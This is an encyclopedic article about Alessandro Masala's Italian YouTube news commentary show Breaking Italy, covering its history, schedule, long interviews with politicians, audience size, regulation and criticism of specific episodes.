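# Alessandro Masala and the Italian YouTube news show Breaking Italy

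## How Breaking Italy began in 2011 and how the daily show works

Alessandro Masala (born 1984) is an Italian video maker from Cagliari, the largest city in Sardinia. Since August 2011 he has presented Breaking Italy, a YouTube show where he goes through and comments on the day's news. On screen he goes by Shy. This kind of programme is usually called infotainment, meaning news that is also meant to entertain. Masala says he is not a journalist. He started with much less than the team and several hundred thousand subscribers he has now.

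### From hotels to YouTube

Masala's fullest account of himself is a short self-portrait on Viral Mango, a website of influencer profiles. He says he was raised in Cagliari and came back after a spell in the Italian hotel trade, which convinced him that life "must be lived in a decidedly more creative way". He calls himself a geek by birth and a self-taught visual artist who works in front of the canvas and behind the camera, and says he wants to make things that please him as much as they please other people.

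Viral Mango is a poor source. Its profile of Masala has no references and does not name the interview from which the passage comes. But the passage is in his own voice, in English that looks like a literal translation from Italian, and the birthplace and year match those in the Italian press. It must date from after the launch, because Masala ends it by mentioning Breaking Italy as an already well-known show. He explains why he left hotels but not why he chose the news, and he names no programme as his model.

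In the same passage he introduces himself as "Shooter Hates You", the name he used online before "Shy" replaced it. His page on the film and television database IMDb, *Alessandro Masala*, lists both nicknames and two early acting credits. He appeared as Shooter Hates You in Chatroulette: Fancazzisti ANOnimi (roughly "Slackers Anonymous", with a rude pun), which IMDb dates from 2011 to 2014. He also played a vlogger, someone who keeps a video diary, in a 2012 episode of the web series Freaks!, which began in 2011. Masala was acting in web series while Breaking Italy was already running. An early version of the channel's description presents him as Alessandro "Shooter Hates You", and the name was still his Instagram handle in April 2022.

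Masala joined YouTube at about the time Italians were starting to be able to earn a living from it. The site launched in Italian in 2007, and much of what Italians uploaded at first was songs, television clips, comic redubbings of films and improvised home videos. Lacriola (2026), in *Un cambiamento mediatico. Un approccio storico a YouTube Italia*, dates the first regular series to around 2008 or 2009 and the beginning of a real community to 2011 and 2012, when the better-known creators began to seek each other out and make videos together. The first networks, businesses through which creators could make money from their videos, appeared in the same period. Pay rose with views, so the sums were small at first and a hobby became a job only gradually. These years are approximate, because Lacriola relies partly on fan-written wikis and forums and warns that their dates can be wrong.

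Masala opened the channel on 8 August 2011, according to *Breaking Italy YouTube Channel Stats*, a page by vidIQ, a company that sells tools to YouTubers. *Breaking Italy* (2017), a page on the online television database TheTVDB, dates the first episode to the next day. IMDb credits Masala as presenter, director, editor, writer and producer. These credits suggest that he made the show more or less alone, but IMDb's contributors have entered only a small fraction of the episodes, so the credits don't establish for how long.

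News was an unusual choice for an Italian YouTube show. In January 2016, more than four years after Breaking Italy began, Scuola di giornalismo “Walter Tobagi”'s *La parentesi dei Millennials* (2016), a magazine by trainee journalists in Milan, looked at what Italians were watching on YouTube. The three biggest Italian channels offered video games, comedy, recipes and make-up lessons. The students asked whether the same approach could work for news, and named two Italian experiments, Breaking Italy and Parliamone ("Let's talk about it"), both run by Masala. Another article in the same issue reported that Italy had no website devoted entirely to video journalism.

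YouTube had shared advertising money with creators since 2007, usually from a commercial before the video. In the magazine, the students estimated that a channel needed more than 450,000 to 600,000 subscribers to earn properly, and that below that it remained a hobby. Masala's two channels had almost 250,000 between them after more than 800 episodes. The estimate is rough and leaves out whatever sponsors paid him directly, but it suggests that he kept up a near-daily programme for years before advertising alone could have supported it.

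### What happens in an episode

An episode runs about 20 minutes and comes out at seven in the evening, according to TheTVDB. vidIQ measured an average length of just under 22 minutes across the channel's videos in November 2024.

Masala first has to choose his stories. According to the channel's description, the show covers "the most interesting news of the day", but the Milan students wrote that he takes the most important stories and tries to make them interesting. In the early description with the old nickname, the topics range from crime and local events to technology and foreign affairs.

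Two consecutive episodes from the autumn of 2016 show how much the subjects vary. *Scoperto da hacker un nuovo modo per danneggiare gli YouTubers!* ("Hackers discover a new way to harm YouTubers!") is about an attempt at blackmail. Its synopsis on BetaSeries is a comic monologue about YouTubers who earn more than "you, me and both our extended families put together" and are told every three seconds or so to go and work down a mine. The hackers wanted a little of that "sweet, sweet YouTube money". Their plan went badly, but according to the synopsis others may try again. The next episode dealt with Gorino, a village in the Po delta where residents had put up barricades to keep migrants out. Its title uses a swear word against the people who did not care that the migrants were women and children. The jokey voice of the first episode turns to anger in the second.

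After picking a story, Masala explains the background. In early 2024 a critic for the online magazine MOW watched a run of episodes, reported that he had dozed off, and attacked the show's arguments at length. But even he granted that Masala puts events in context, goes into detail, and uses edited footage to carry the narrative, enough to give viewers at least a basic grasp of the subject.

Masala adds his opinion to the reconstruction and conveys much of it through his delivery. MOW's critic describes a quiet voice, small grimaces of disapproval and long pauses while he looks at the camera. Masala also talks to his viewers as if he knew them. While explaining the difference between anti-Zionism and antisemitism, he broke off to ask whether they could get this message across, told the audience he loved them, and sent a kiss.

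The episode of 21 December 2023, "They want to cancel Christmas, the nativity scene, the cotechino" (a pork sausage that Italians eat over the holidays), shows how Masala combines jokes with argument. He criticises Mario Giordano and his talk show on the television channel Rete 4, Fuori dal coro, over the yearly alarm that Muslims are about to take Christmas away. He makes fun of the traditions that Giordano presents as under threat, saying that he loves Christmas but has no idea what agnolotti (a filled pasta) are. He then argues that Christmas now has a symbolic value that non-Christians share in. He adds that campaigns like this one never mention Chinese immigrants, which suggests to him that the talk of one population replacing another is really aimed at Islam. He calls this populism, a way of exploiting fear, and insists that news worthy of the name has to deal with complexity.

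The episode of 11 January 2024, on Donald Trump's renewed talk of taking the United States out of NATO, has less comedy. Masala moves from the report to its consequences, saying that Europe could not stand up to a force like Russia's and that he doubts people realise how much would change. His explanation and his alarm are hard to tell apart. MOW's critic chose both episodes in order to criticise them, so their politics may not be typical of the show. In both, though, Masala takes a story from the news, gives some background, and then adds his own view, which he openly presents as his.

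The programme also has sponsors. MOW's critic thought Masala was shrewdly attentive to them, and to digital and show business news. The channel's description lists separate email addresses for sponsors and the newsroom.

According to the same description, Masala presents the news as a stimulus to "the development of critical thinking". In 2016 the Milan students quoted a lighter aim, to make the news interesting "without taking ourselves too seriously". The Christmas episode does some of both, as Masala laughs at a claim viewers may have heard on television and then asks which immigrants it leaves out.

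### Four evenings a week, or five

TheTVDB divides the show into year-long seasons with a summer break, though the break hardly existed in the first years. As of 2 February 2026, it listed 2,372 regular episodes.

| Season | Period | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2011 to August 2012 | 180 |
| 2 | August 2012 to July 2013 | 252 |
| 3 | August 2013 to June 2014 | 203 |
| 4 | September 2014 to July 2015 | 157 |
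| 5 | September 2015 to April 2016 | 140 |
| 6 | September 2016 to July 2017 | 181 |
| 7 | September 2017 to July 2018 | 150 |
| 8 | September 2018 to July 2019 | 134 |
| 9 | September 2019 to July 2020 | 145 |
| 10 | September 2020 to July 2021 | 153 |
| 11 | September 2021 to June 2022 | 123 |
| 12 | September 2022 to July 2023 | 152 |
| 13 | September 2023 to July 2024 | 159 |
| 14 | September 2024 to July 2025 | 159 |
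| 15 | September 2025 to 2 February 2026 | 84 |

Volunteers compile this list, and one of them created the entry for Breaking Italy only on 31 May 2017, nearly six years after the show launched. They must have added the first five seasons and most of the sixth after they aired. Those seasons also have the most surprising numbers, so the early figures are probably less reliable than the later ones.

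Luca Casadei, whose company scouts for internet talent, told the Milan students that an audience grows only if a creator posts at least once a week. Masala's lowest count for a full season was 123 episodes, an average of more than two a week over the whole year. He made the most episodes in season 2, with 252, followed by 203 in season 3 and between 123 and 181 a season from season 4 on. The count barely changed between seasons 12 and 14.

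Sources differ on the weekly schedule. The channel's description gives Monday to Thursday, both in its early version and in the one from November 2024, and so does TheTVDB. MOW's critic wrote Monday to Friday, but the episode count for the season he was watching, Season 13, fits four days a week better. It has 159 episodes between September and July. At four a week they would fill just under 40 weeks, about what one would expect with a Christmas break, but at five a week they would fill only 32. The critic may have counted other uploads. Viral Mango put the channel at about 2,200 videos in April 2022, when TheTVDB's list of regular episodes had not yet passed 1,818, so several hundred videos either weren't part of the daily show or were episodes that TheTVDB's volunteers missed.

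But four episodes a week cannot account for the early years. TheTVDB lists 252 episodes for season 2, but there were only 209 days from Monday to Thursday between the start of August 2012 and the end of July 2013. Season 3 has 203 episodes for 190 such days. Either Masala also worked Fridays, or he sometimes posted twice in a day, or TheTVDB's volunteers counted extra videos. A five-day week would be the simplest explanation, but in season 2 it would have left him only nine weekdays off all year, including August and Christmas, so the count probably includes some extras. Season 5 exceeds the four-a-week limit by one episode, and every later season fits within it. If there was a regular Friday episode, Masala had most likely dropped it by 2017.

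TheTVDB's volunteers list 12 specials separately from the regular episodes. They include a February 2022 conversation with Marco Cappato about the proposed referendums on cannabis and euthanasia, and another later that month with Jacopo Giliberto about whether Italy could manage without Russian energy. These occasional interviews run 20 to 40 minutes, whereas Masala does nearly all the talking in the usual format. The regular episodes have continued at their earlier pace. From September 2025 to 2 February 2026, he made 84 of the 89 episodes possible on a Monday-to-Thursday schedule.

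## The team, the long interviews and the audience, 2016 to 2026

### From one man to a newsroom

Masala tends to announce changes to the show in short videos between seasons. On 29 August 2016, near the end of a break that had begun in April, the longest between any two seasons, he posted a 20-minute video titled "News on the horizon? 5 answers!". He posted a similar 11-minute video for the 2021–22 season on 10 September 2021, and the 14-minute "Meet the Team!" on 25 January 2022. TheTVDB's volunteers list all three among the show's specials, but only by title and length, so the list shows that Masala had a team by early 2022 but not who was in it or what they did.

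Masala may have hired his staff fairly late. For a long interview from August 2019, TheTVDB's *Michele Boldrin* (2020) still credits him as writer and director. Credits entered by fans are often incomplete, though, and somebody else may well have been behind the cameras. By November 2024 the newsroom had its own email address, which also suggests there was a staff, and the address for sponsors was for events too.

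Breaking Italy has no published headcount, but a comparable channel does. Valentina Tonutti, a social media consultant, wrote in her newsletter that 18 people work on the channel of Ale Della Giusta, another Italian YouTuber. Her *Chi ci informa davvero sui social nel 2025* cites him as an Italian example of creators turning into small media companies, alongside the Frenchman Hugo Travers, who has more than 20 collaborators. Masala seems to see himself in similar terms. His Instagram profile described him as an "imprenditore" (entrepreneur), and MOW's critic remarked drily that it showed.

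How much the business earns is harder to establish. In November 2024 vidIQ estimated the channel's advertising income at $9,600 to $28,700 a month. It calculated this from views, with every daily estimate coming to between $2.50 and $7.50 per thousand, so YouTube may have paid Masala more or less than that. As a rough check, even the top of the range would give a staff of 18 less than $1,600 each a month, before rent, equipment or Masala's own pay. If his team is close to that size, YouTube advertising can't be what pays for it.

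The most likely source of income is sponsors. Masala has also recorded interviews in front of theatre audiences, though MOW's critic doesn't say whether they paid for tickets. The audio edition of the interviews probably brings in some money too, since its episode notes include the standard notice about advertising choices from Megaphone, a company that places ads in podcasts. The notes are reproduced in *Breaking Italy Night*, a page in Rephonic's podcast database. Neither vidIQ nor MOW mentions paid subscriptions.

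### Two hours on a Saturday afternoon

The theatre recordings belong to Breaking Italy Night, Masala's series of long interviews. He tried out the format on 20 April 2019, a month before the European elections, by interviewing Andrea Venzon of Volt, a party that campaigns across several European countries. The pilot lasted 132 minutes, according to TheTVDB's *Breaking Italy Night* (2019). The regular series began on 18 May as the Breaking Italy Podcast, and Masala made eight episodes before it stopped in March 2020. Italy's first lockdown began that month and would have made in-person interviews difficult, but he may have had other reasons for stopping.

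He brought it back in October 2021, a month after his video about the new season, and from then on made roughly one episode a month. There were nine in 2021–22, nine in 2022–23 and six between January and June 2024, bringing the total to 32 plus the pilot. TheTVDB lists the usual slot as three o'clock on Saturday afternoon, despite the later name.

The average episode lasts 134 minutes, about six times as long as the daily show. The interviews also got longer, from an average of just over two hours in the second season to almost two and a half in the fourth, according to TheTVDB's running times. The longest episode from 2021 onwards is the 167-minute interview with Matteo Renzi, a former prime minister, in April 2024.

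The guests changed as well. An early one was the economist Michele Boldrin, who talked with Masala for 161 minutes in August 2019. Many of the second season's guests came from entertainment and the internet. It opened with Barbascura X, who makes comic science videos, and later featured the rapper Fedez, the comedy group The Jackal and the cartoonist Sio. Journalists also appeared, including Francesco Costa of the online newspaper Il Post and Giulia Pompili, who covers Asia.

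In the third season Masala spent more time on how other people report the news. He asked Luca Sofri, the founder of Il Post, why anyone would bet on journalism in Italy, and Cecilia Sala how a reporter comes to cover wars. Roberto Saviano, who has lived under police protection since he wrote about the Camorra, the Naples mafia, talked about his ideas, life and police escort. These subjects come from the episode titles in TheTVDB's list, which also includes a pop group, a comedian and a television presenter.

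In the fourth season, which ran for half a year, Masala no longer interviewed entertainers. TheTVDB lists two former prime ministers, Renzi and Giuseppe Conte, and four well-known journalists: Marco Travaglio, who edits the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano; Sigfrido Ranucci, of the investigative programme Report; and Giovanni Floris and Lilli Gruber, who both present television political talk shows. Masala says he isn't a journalist himself.

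The last episode of Breaking Italy Night, with Gruber, came out on 1 June 2024. TheTVDB's volunteers have marked the series as ended, and in May 2026 Rephonic listed 32 episodes, with hers the most recent. Masala didn't give up long conversations at once. On 27 July 2024 he posted a 111-minute conversation with Patrick Zaki about activism and Zaki's detention in Egypt. TheTVDB files it under the daily show's specials, but it is much closer in length to Breaking Italy Night than to the 20-to-40-minute interviews listed with it.

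### Schlein, Conte and the search for young voters

Elly Schlein appeared on 18 February 2023. The summary of the audio edition, Breaking Italy's *Ep. 22* (2023), describes her as a candidate in the primaries of the Democratic Party (PD), the largest party of the Italian centre-left. Eight days later she beat Stefano Bonaccini, the governor of Emilia-Romagna, for the party leadership in a vote of more than a million people. Her win was a surprise, as ANSA's *New PD leader Schlein vows to be problem for govt* (2023) reported, and made her, at 37, the party's youngest leader and the first woman to hold the post.

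People who were not party members could vote in the final round, so Schlein had good reason to spend more than two hours talking to viewers who might never have attended a party meeting. It is not known whether the interview won her any votes.

TheTVDB lists the video as "Everything there is to know about Elly Schlein, secretary of the Democratic Party", a job she didn't yet have when it came out. Presumably Masala changed the title after she won, to reach people who were looking her up. The title suggests a portrait of her, but neither it nor the summary of the audio edition includes any of his questions.

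Conte appeared on the show on 10 February 2024. He had been prime minister from 2018 to 2021 and then led the Five Star Movement, which faced European elections in June. According to MOW's critic, several newspapers ran headlines announcing with great emphasis that Conte was hunting for young voters on a YouTube channel with 822,000 subscribers. The critic mocked their excitement, pointing out that a few politicians had already made such appearances, including Schlein on the same show.

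The headlines the critic relays are about where Conte was speaking, not what he said. The motive is also the newspapers' interpretation, though a fairly safe one. The title of the 152-minute video, "Giuseppe Conte, from Volturara Appula to prime minister", refers to the village in Puglia where he was born and suggests that Masala took him through his life story. The title of the Renzi episode two months later, about who Renzi really is, suggests a similar approach.

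A politician can't fill two and a half hours with the lines he has prepared for a ten-minute television slot, so viewers may learn how he thinks. But a guest who spends much of that time on his childhood and career also gets a lot of friendly exposure. Whether Conte showed how he thinks or mainly got friendly exposure depends on how hard Masala pressed him, which the titles don't show.

Conte gave a more conventional YouTube interview on 15 January 2026, as a guest on Nessuno escluso ("No one excluded"), a live talk show by the news company Will Media. The summary of Will's *Intervista a Giuseppe Conte su referendum, Ucraina e Iran* lists current political questions: a coming referendum, an alliance with the PD, aid to Ukraine and a motion supporting the protests in Iran. The show goes out for an hour twice a week, so the kind of interview that newspapers had written about in 2024 was now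 part of a regular schedule. Cecilia Sala, Masala's guest in 2022, was on the same episode to discuss Iran.

The party politicians on Masala's list from 2021 onwards are Schlein, Conte, Renzi and, in March 2022, Giuditta Pini, then a PD member of parliament. All come from the centre-left or the opposition, and none from the parties of Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition. Masala may not have invited politicians from those parties, or they may have turned him down.

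Meloni chose a different show, Pulp Podcast, for an appearance in the last days of the campaign for the constitutional referendum of March 2026. Reuters Institute's *Italy* (2026) describes it as a video podcast hosted by a popular rapper and YouTuber. The rapper is Fedez, who had been on Breaking Italy Night in December 2021. Like Schlein, Meloni appeared just before a vote, but she was a sitting prime minister defending a reform of the judiciary. She probably also reached some of Masala's audience, since Rephonic lists Pulp Podcast among the five shows whose listeners overlap most with those of Breaking Italy Night.

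Italian rules known as par condicio require broadcasters to give competing sides fair access during a campaign. *Informazione e referendum*, by the communications regulator AGCOM, discusses how the aims of those rules could be applied to digital media, and mentions that AGCOM has already written to the government about revising the law.

### How many people watch

Breaking Italy had 822,000 subscribers in early 2024, more than three times as many as Masala's two channels had between them in January 2016. On 7 November 2024, vidIQ counted 887,000 subscribers and 313.4 million views since the launch. That count, now two years old, is the latest with a clear date. In November 2024 the channel was gaining about 3,000 subscribers a month, and at that rate it would take just over three years to reach a million.

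Views are a better measure of the show's audience than subscribers, because the subscriber count includes people who have stopped watching but not unsubscribed, and leaves out regular viewers who never subscribed. vidIQ's daily figures add up to 3.82 million views for the 30 days to 7 November 2024. A Monday-to-Thursday schedule would have allowed 18 episodes in that period, which gives about 210,000 views per episode. With the three uploads a week that vidIQ reports, the average would be closer to 300,000.

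So a typical episode probably gets between a quarter and a third as many views as the channel has subscribers. Even this estimate is generous, because the total includes views of old videos and repeat views. The audience is still large for 20 minutes of news commentary in Italian, four times a week.

MOW's critic, who disliked Breaking Italy, called it a successful example of infotainment on the Italian web and one of the longest-lived. That claim is more cautious and better supported than "most watched". Rankings do little to show whether the show is one of the largest in the country. HypeAuditor, an influencer-marketing company, ranks Il Fatto Quotidiano first for views among Italian news and politics channels, with 17,600 in a month, and its top five "YouTubers" in the category include a cryptocurrency channel and one about iPhones. Breaking Italy had more than 17,600 views on every day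 for which vidIQ recorded any, so HypeAuditor must be counting something else or missing many views.

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, has better data. Each year it asks a sample of Italians which brands they have used for news in the past week, and a brand's weekly reach is the share who name it. In 2026, Il Post reached 15% of people under 35 and Will Media reached 11%. Breaking Italy doesn't appear in the institute's account of Italy.

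This is weak evidence that few people watch the show. Respondents choose from a list that fits only a limited number of brands, so nobody could pick Masala's show if it wasn't on the list. The institute also warns that its charts are not exhaustive. The figures for young people rest on small numbers. *Digital News Report Italia 2025* (Cornia, Ferrando and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,008 people, of whom 414 were under 35, and 11% of that group is about 45 people.

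A survey that lets people type in names would suit Masala better, because it picks up individuals that no researcher thought to list. The Reuters Institute used this method in a study of news creators in 24 countries, asking people whom they paid attention to on social media. French respondents named Travers more than any other creator or journalist. Much like Masala, he explains the news to young people and interviews politicians. The study did not cover Italy, and until someone asks Italians the same question, Breaking Italy's place among the country's most watched current affairs shows remains plausible but unproven.

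AGCOM's *Linee guida volte a garantire il rispetto delle disposizioni del Testo unico* (2025) and the code of conduct approved with them that July apply to creators who do paid work and have at least 500,000 followers or a million average monthly views on one platform. These creators must label advertising, present facts truthfully and check them, including by naming their sources. Masala was well past both thresholds in November 2024 and has sponsors, so the code almost certainly applies to him. However, AGCOM did not intend to penalise anyone until it had cleaned up its register of large influencers, which was due out in July 2026 (Colombo, *July list of relevant influencers available*).

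## What the show says about the news, and how it treats technology and AI

### A commentator who sometimes reports

MOW's critic thought Masala was right to make clear that he isn't a journalist, but added that journalists also reconstruct events and give their opinions, and that Masala just seems to take himself less seriously. In Italy, "journalist" also has a legal meaning, because professional journalists have to join a register with its own disciplinary rules, so the disclaimer may partly describe his legal status.

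Whether Masala is on the journalists' register doesn't tell viewers how much checking he does. Someone who learns about NATO from him needs the facts to be right either way, and under its 2025 code AGCOM now expects large creators to check their facts whether or not they are registered. Masala has some training in the subject because he studied political science, according to MOW's critic.

The show also occasionally does its own reporting. On 26 April 2023, the day after the holiday that marks Italy's liberation from Nazi occupation and fascism, Masala posted a 37-minute special that TheTVDB lists as "Liberation Day: thrown out of the marches – full interviews". The word "full" suggests he had already used extracts in a regular episode.

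The newsroom's members also discuss the day's news on a podcast, Grandi Linee (roughly "In Broad Terms"), from Monday to Thursday while they prepare the next episode of the show. Rephonic's *Grandi Linee* lists 344 episodes. In episode 297, according to the same page, the hosts asked whether a corruption case was a smear timed for the elections. They speculated, in cautious terms, that politics might explain the timing because the vote was so close.

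Listeners disagree about how well this works. One liked hearing several people discuss a story, because the different voices softened the worst news. Another, who had followed Breaking Italy for years, complained that the podcast had turned into bar talk, in which people brought up stories casually and lacked the comic talent to be funny about them. MOW's critic made a similar complaint about Masala's own humour.

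### The Christmas episode

In February 2024, the critic advised Masala's followers to think critically about what he leaves out, and used the episode of 21 December 2023 as an example.

He agreed with much of it. He considered Mario Giordano's Fuori dal coro the most unwatchable talk show on Italian television, and he fully endorsed Masala's demand that news deal with complexity. But he complained that Masala then oversimplified as well.

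The critic argued that secular teachers are the ones who tone down Christmas in schools, out of an excessive respect for Muslims, and that Masala failed to mention this. Muslims don't ask for it, he said, because they tend to be more religious than other Italians and have nothing against Christian rites.

A dispute from that autumn fits this account. In late October 2023 the European University Institute, a graduate university in Fiesole, near Florence, drew criticism for a note on its website, part of a plan for ethnic and racial equality. Il Piccolo's *Buona Festa d’Inverno* (2023) ("Happy Winter Festival") recalls the row and remarks that Christmas can repeatedly mobilise politicians, including Giorgia Meloni. In or around the week of Masala's episode, her party introduced a bill to stop schools from cancelling nativity scenes, Christmas or Easter. Left-wing politicians objected that Italy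 is a secular state, as The European Conservative's *Meloni Party Wants to Save Christmas in Schools* reported. The magazine is sympathetic to Meloni's side, and the bill is not evidence of how many schools had cancelled these celebrations.

If Masala did leave out the secular institutions, he didn't tell viewers where some of these stories come from, which they needed to know. But including them would have helped his argument. If teachers and administrators drop the nativity scene while Muslims don't mind it, Giordano has even less reason to warn that Muslims are about to take Christmas away.

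The critic was less convincing about immigration. Masala had said that these campaigns single out Islam and ignore the Chinese. The critic replied that Muslims cause more fear because they are the vast majority of Italy's immigrants. He gave no figures, and the claim is wrong. Romanians are the largest foreign community in Italy, and most of them are Orthodox Christians. Even if the claim were true, it would only explain why the campaigns target Islam, and so would not contradict Masala.

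Two of the critic's smaller objections are fairer. Masala defended Christmas as a symbol that non-Christians can share, which the critic dismissed as sentimental mush. Masala's defence is a weak reply to a believer who wants a nativity scene at school because it depicts the birth of Jesus. The critic also thought "demagogy" was a better word than "populism" for exploiting people's fears. He was probably right, since populism usually means setting the people against an elite, but the change of word doesn't affect Masala's argument.

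### Trump and NATO

The critic thought Masala's alarm in the episode of 11 January 2024 was misplaced because the United States wasn't going to leave NATO. He argued that a declining superpower would hardly dismantle an alliance that it uses to dominate others and that its arms industry needs. He expected Trump, at most, to cut military supplies, withdraw from a front or two, and negotiate with anyone at all. He thought Masala could have learned this from any foreign policy specialist or from common sense.

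But in the lines the critic quotes, Masala describes what would happen if the Americans left, while the critic is discussing how likely that is. Someone can think an American exit is unlikely and still be frightened of it. The critic has a point if Masala told viewers that an exit was about to happen, but neither quotation shows that he did.

Vincenzo Camporini, a general who once headed Italy's armed forces, is the kind of specialist the critic had in mind, and he partly agrees with both the critic and Masala. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The General*, he says that an American exit would not be catastrophic and that "the Alliance would survive". But he worries about losing what the other members can't supply themselves. Only Britain and France would be left with nuclear weapons, and the United States provides essentially all the satellite surveillance. Italy has good satellites of its own, but he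 doesn't consider them equal to the American ones. This supports Masala on how much Europe depends on American forces, though Masala's line that "everything would change" is gloomier than the general's view.

So far, events have been closer to the critic's prediction. The United States was still in NATO at the 2026 summit in Ankara. Trump called Italy "terrible" in the morning and "good" in the afternoon there, and threatened to cut off trade with Spain, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trump runs riot at the NATO summit*. When asked in the Oval Office whether he would consider reducing American troops in Italy and Spain, he replied "Probably", according to L'Unione Sarda's *Trump lashes out at Italy*. Italy has about 13,000 American troops. A reduction would be the kind of partial withdrawal the critic had predicted.

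Still, the critic went too far when he wrote that the United States ending NATO existed only in the nightmares of people like Masala. Trump himself has raised the idea of leaving. An alliance can also lose much of its value without anyone leaving, if its members stop believing that the others would defend them.

### Was Masala too soft on Travaglio?

Two days after the NATO episode, Masala published a 143-minute interview with the newspaper editor Marco Travaglio about war, journalism and democracy. MOW's critic based his charge of soft interviewing on one exchange, in which Travaglio argued that Vladimir Putin was no different from the West in military aggression or hypocrisy, given the wars the West had started. Masala mumbled that a lot of time had passed. According to the critic, the words "Belgrade, Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya" were then enough to silence him. The critic wrote that even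 a YouTuber should have a scrap of cazzimma, a Neapolitan word for ruthless nerve.

If the exchange went like that, Masala's answer was weak, because the age of a war doesn't change whether it was a war of aggression. He was right about the dates, since NATO bombed Belgrade in 1999 and the most recent of the four wars, in Libya, began in 2011.

He could have answered better by pointing out that the United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and that the invasion of Afghanistan followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. He could also have said that the United States never annexed part of Iraq, whereas Russia claims to have annexed several regions of Ukraine. Travaglio could have replied that the Council had authorised neither the bombing of Belgrade nor the invasion of Iraq, and that NATO went well beyond protecting civilians in Libya. Viewers would have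 learned more from that argument than from a list of places.

A follower of Travaglio made the opposite complaint about the interview in a one-star review reproduced by Rephonic, calling Masala smug and ignorant for answering back and sticking to "absurd positions". An anonymous review is poor evidence, but this reviewer clearly wasn't trying to make Masala look tough. Both accounts may be accurate, because the interview lasted well over two hours, which gave Masala time to argue back repeatedly and still get stuck on this point.

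The critic concluded that Breaking Italy is full of "luogocomunismo", a pun that joins the Italian for "cliché" to "communism". He thought its opinions were much like those in the newspapers la Repubblica or Il Foglio, but delivered more quietly and at a lower level. The two episodes partly support him, since Masala's positions on NATO and on Christmas scares were both familiar. But the critic is a self-described "boomer" who prefers traditional journalism.

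He also complained at length about being bored, which is a matter of taste. On Apple Podcasts, the long interviews average 4.8 out of 5 from about 1,500 ratings, and Grandi Linee averages 4.9 from about 4,500. These ratings come mostly from people who chose to listen, so they reflect how much fans enjoy the programmes more than how good Masala's arguments are.

### Technology and AI

Masala pays particular attention to the digital world, as MOW's critic noticed, and the 2016 episode about hackers is one example. He knows that world from working in it, which should help him explain it. He also has a stake when he covers YouTube, because he depends on the company.

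It is unknown how Masala has covered artificial intelligence. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit its processing of personal data for ChatGPT in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). Breaking Italy was in the middle of a season, and this was a national story about an online service, so Masala very probably discussed it. But MOW's critic mentions no episode about AI, and none of the specials that TheTVDB lists up to December 2024 has AI in its title. One of them, a ten-minute round-up of the nine most important stories of 2024, may have included it. Rephonic tags Grandi Linee with "Artificial Intelligence", among other topics, which suggests that the newsroom has at least brought the subject up. These sources don't include Masala's own views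 on how governments should regulate AI or whether it could become dangerous.
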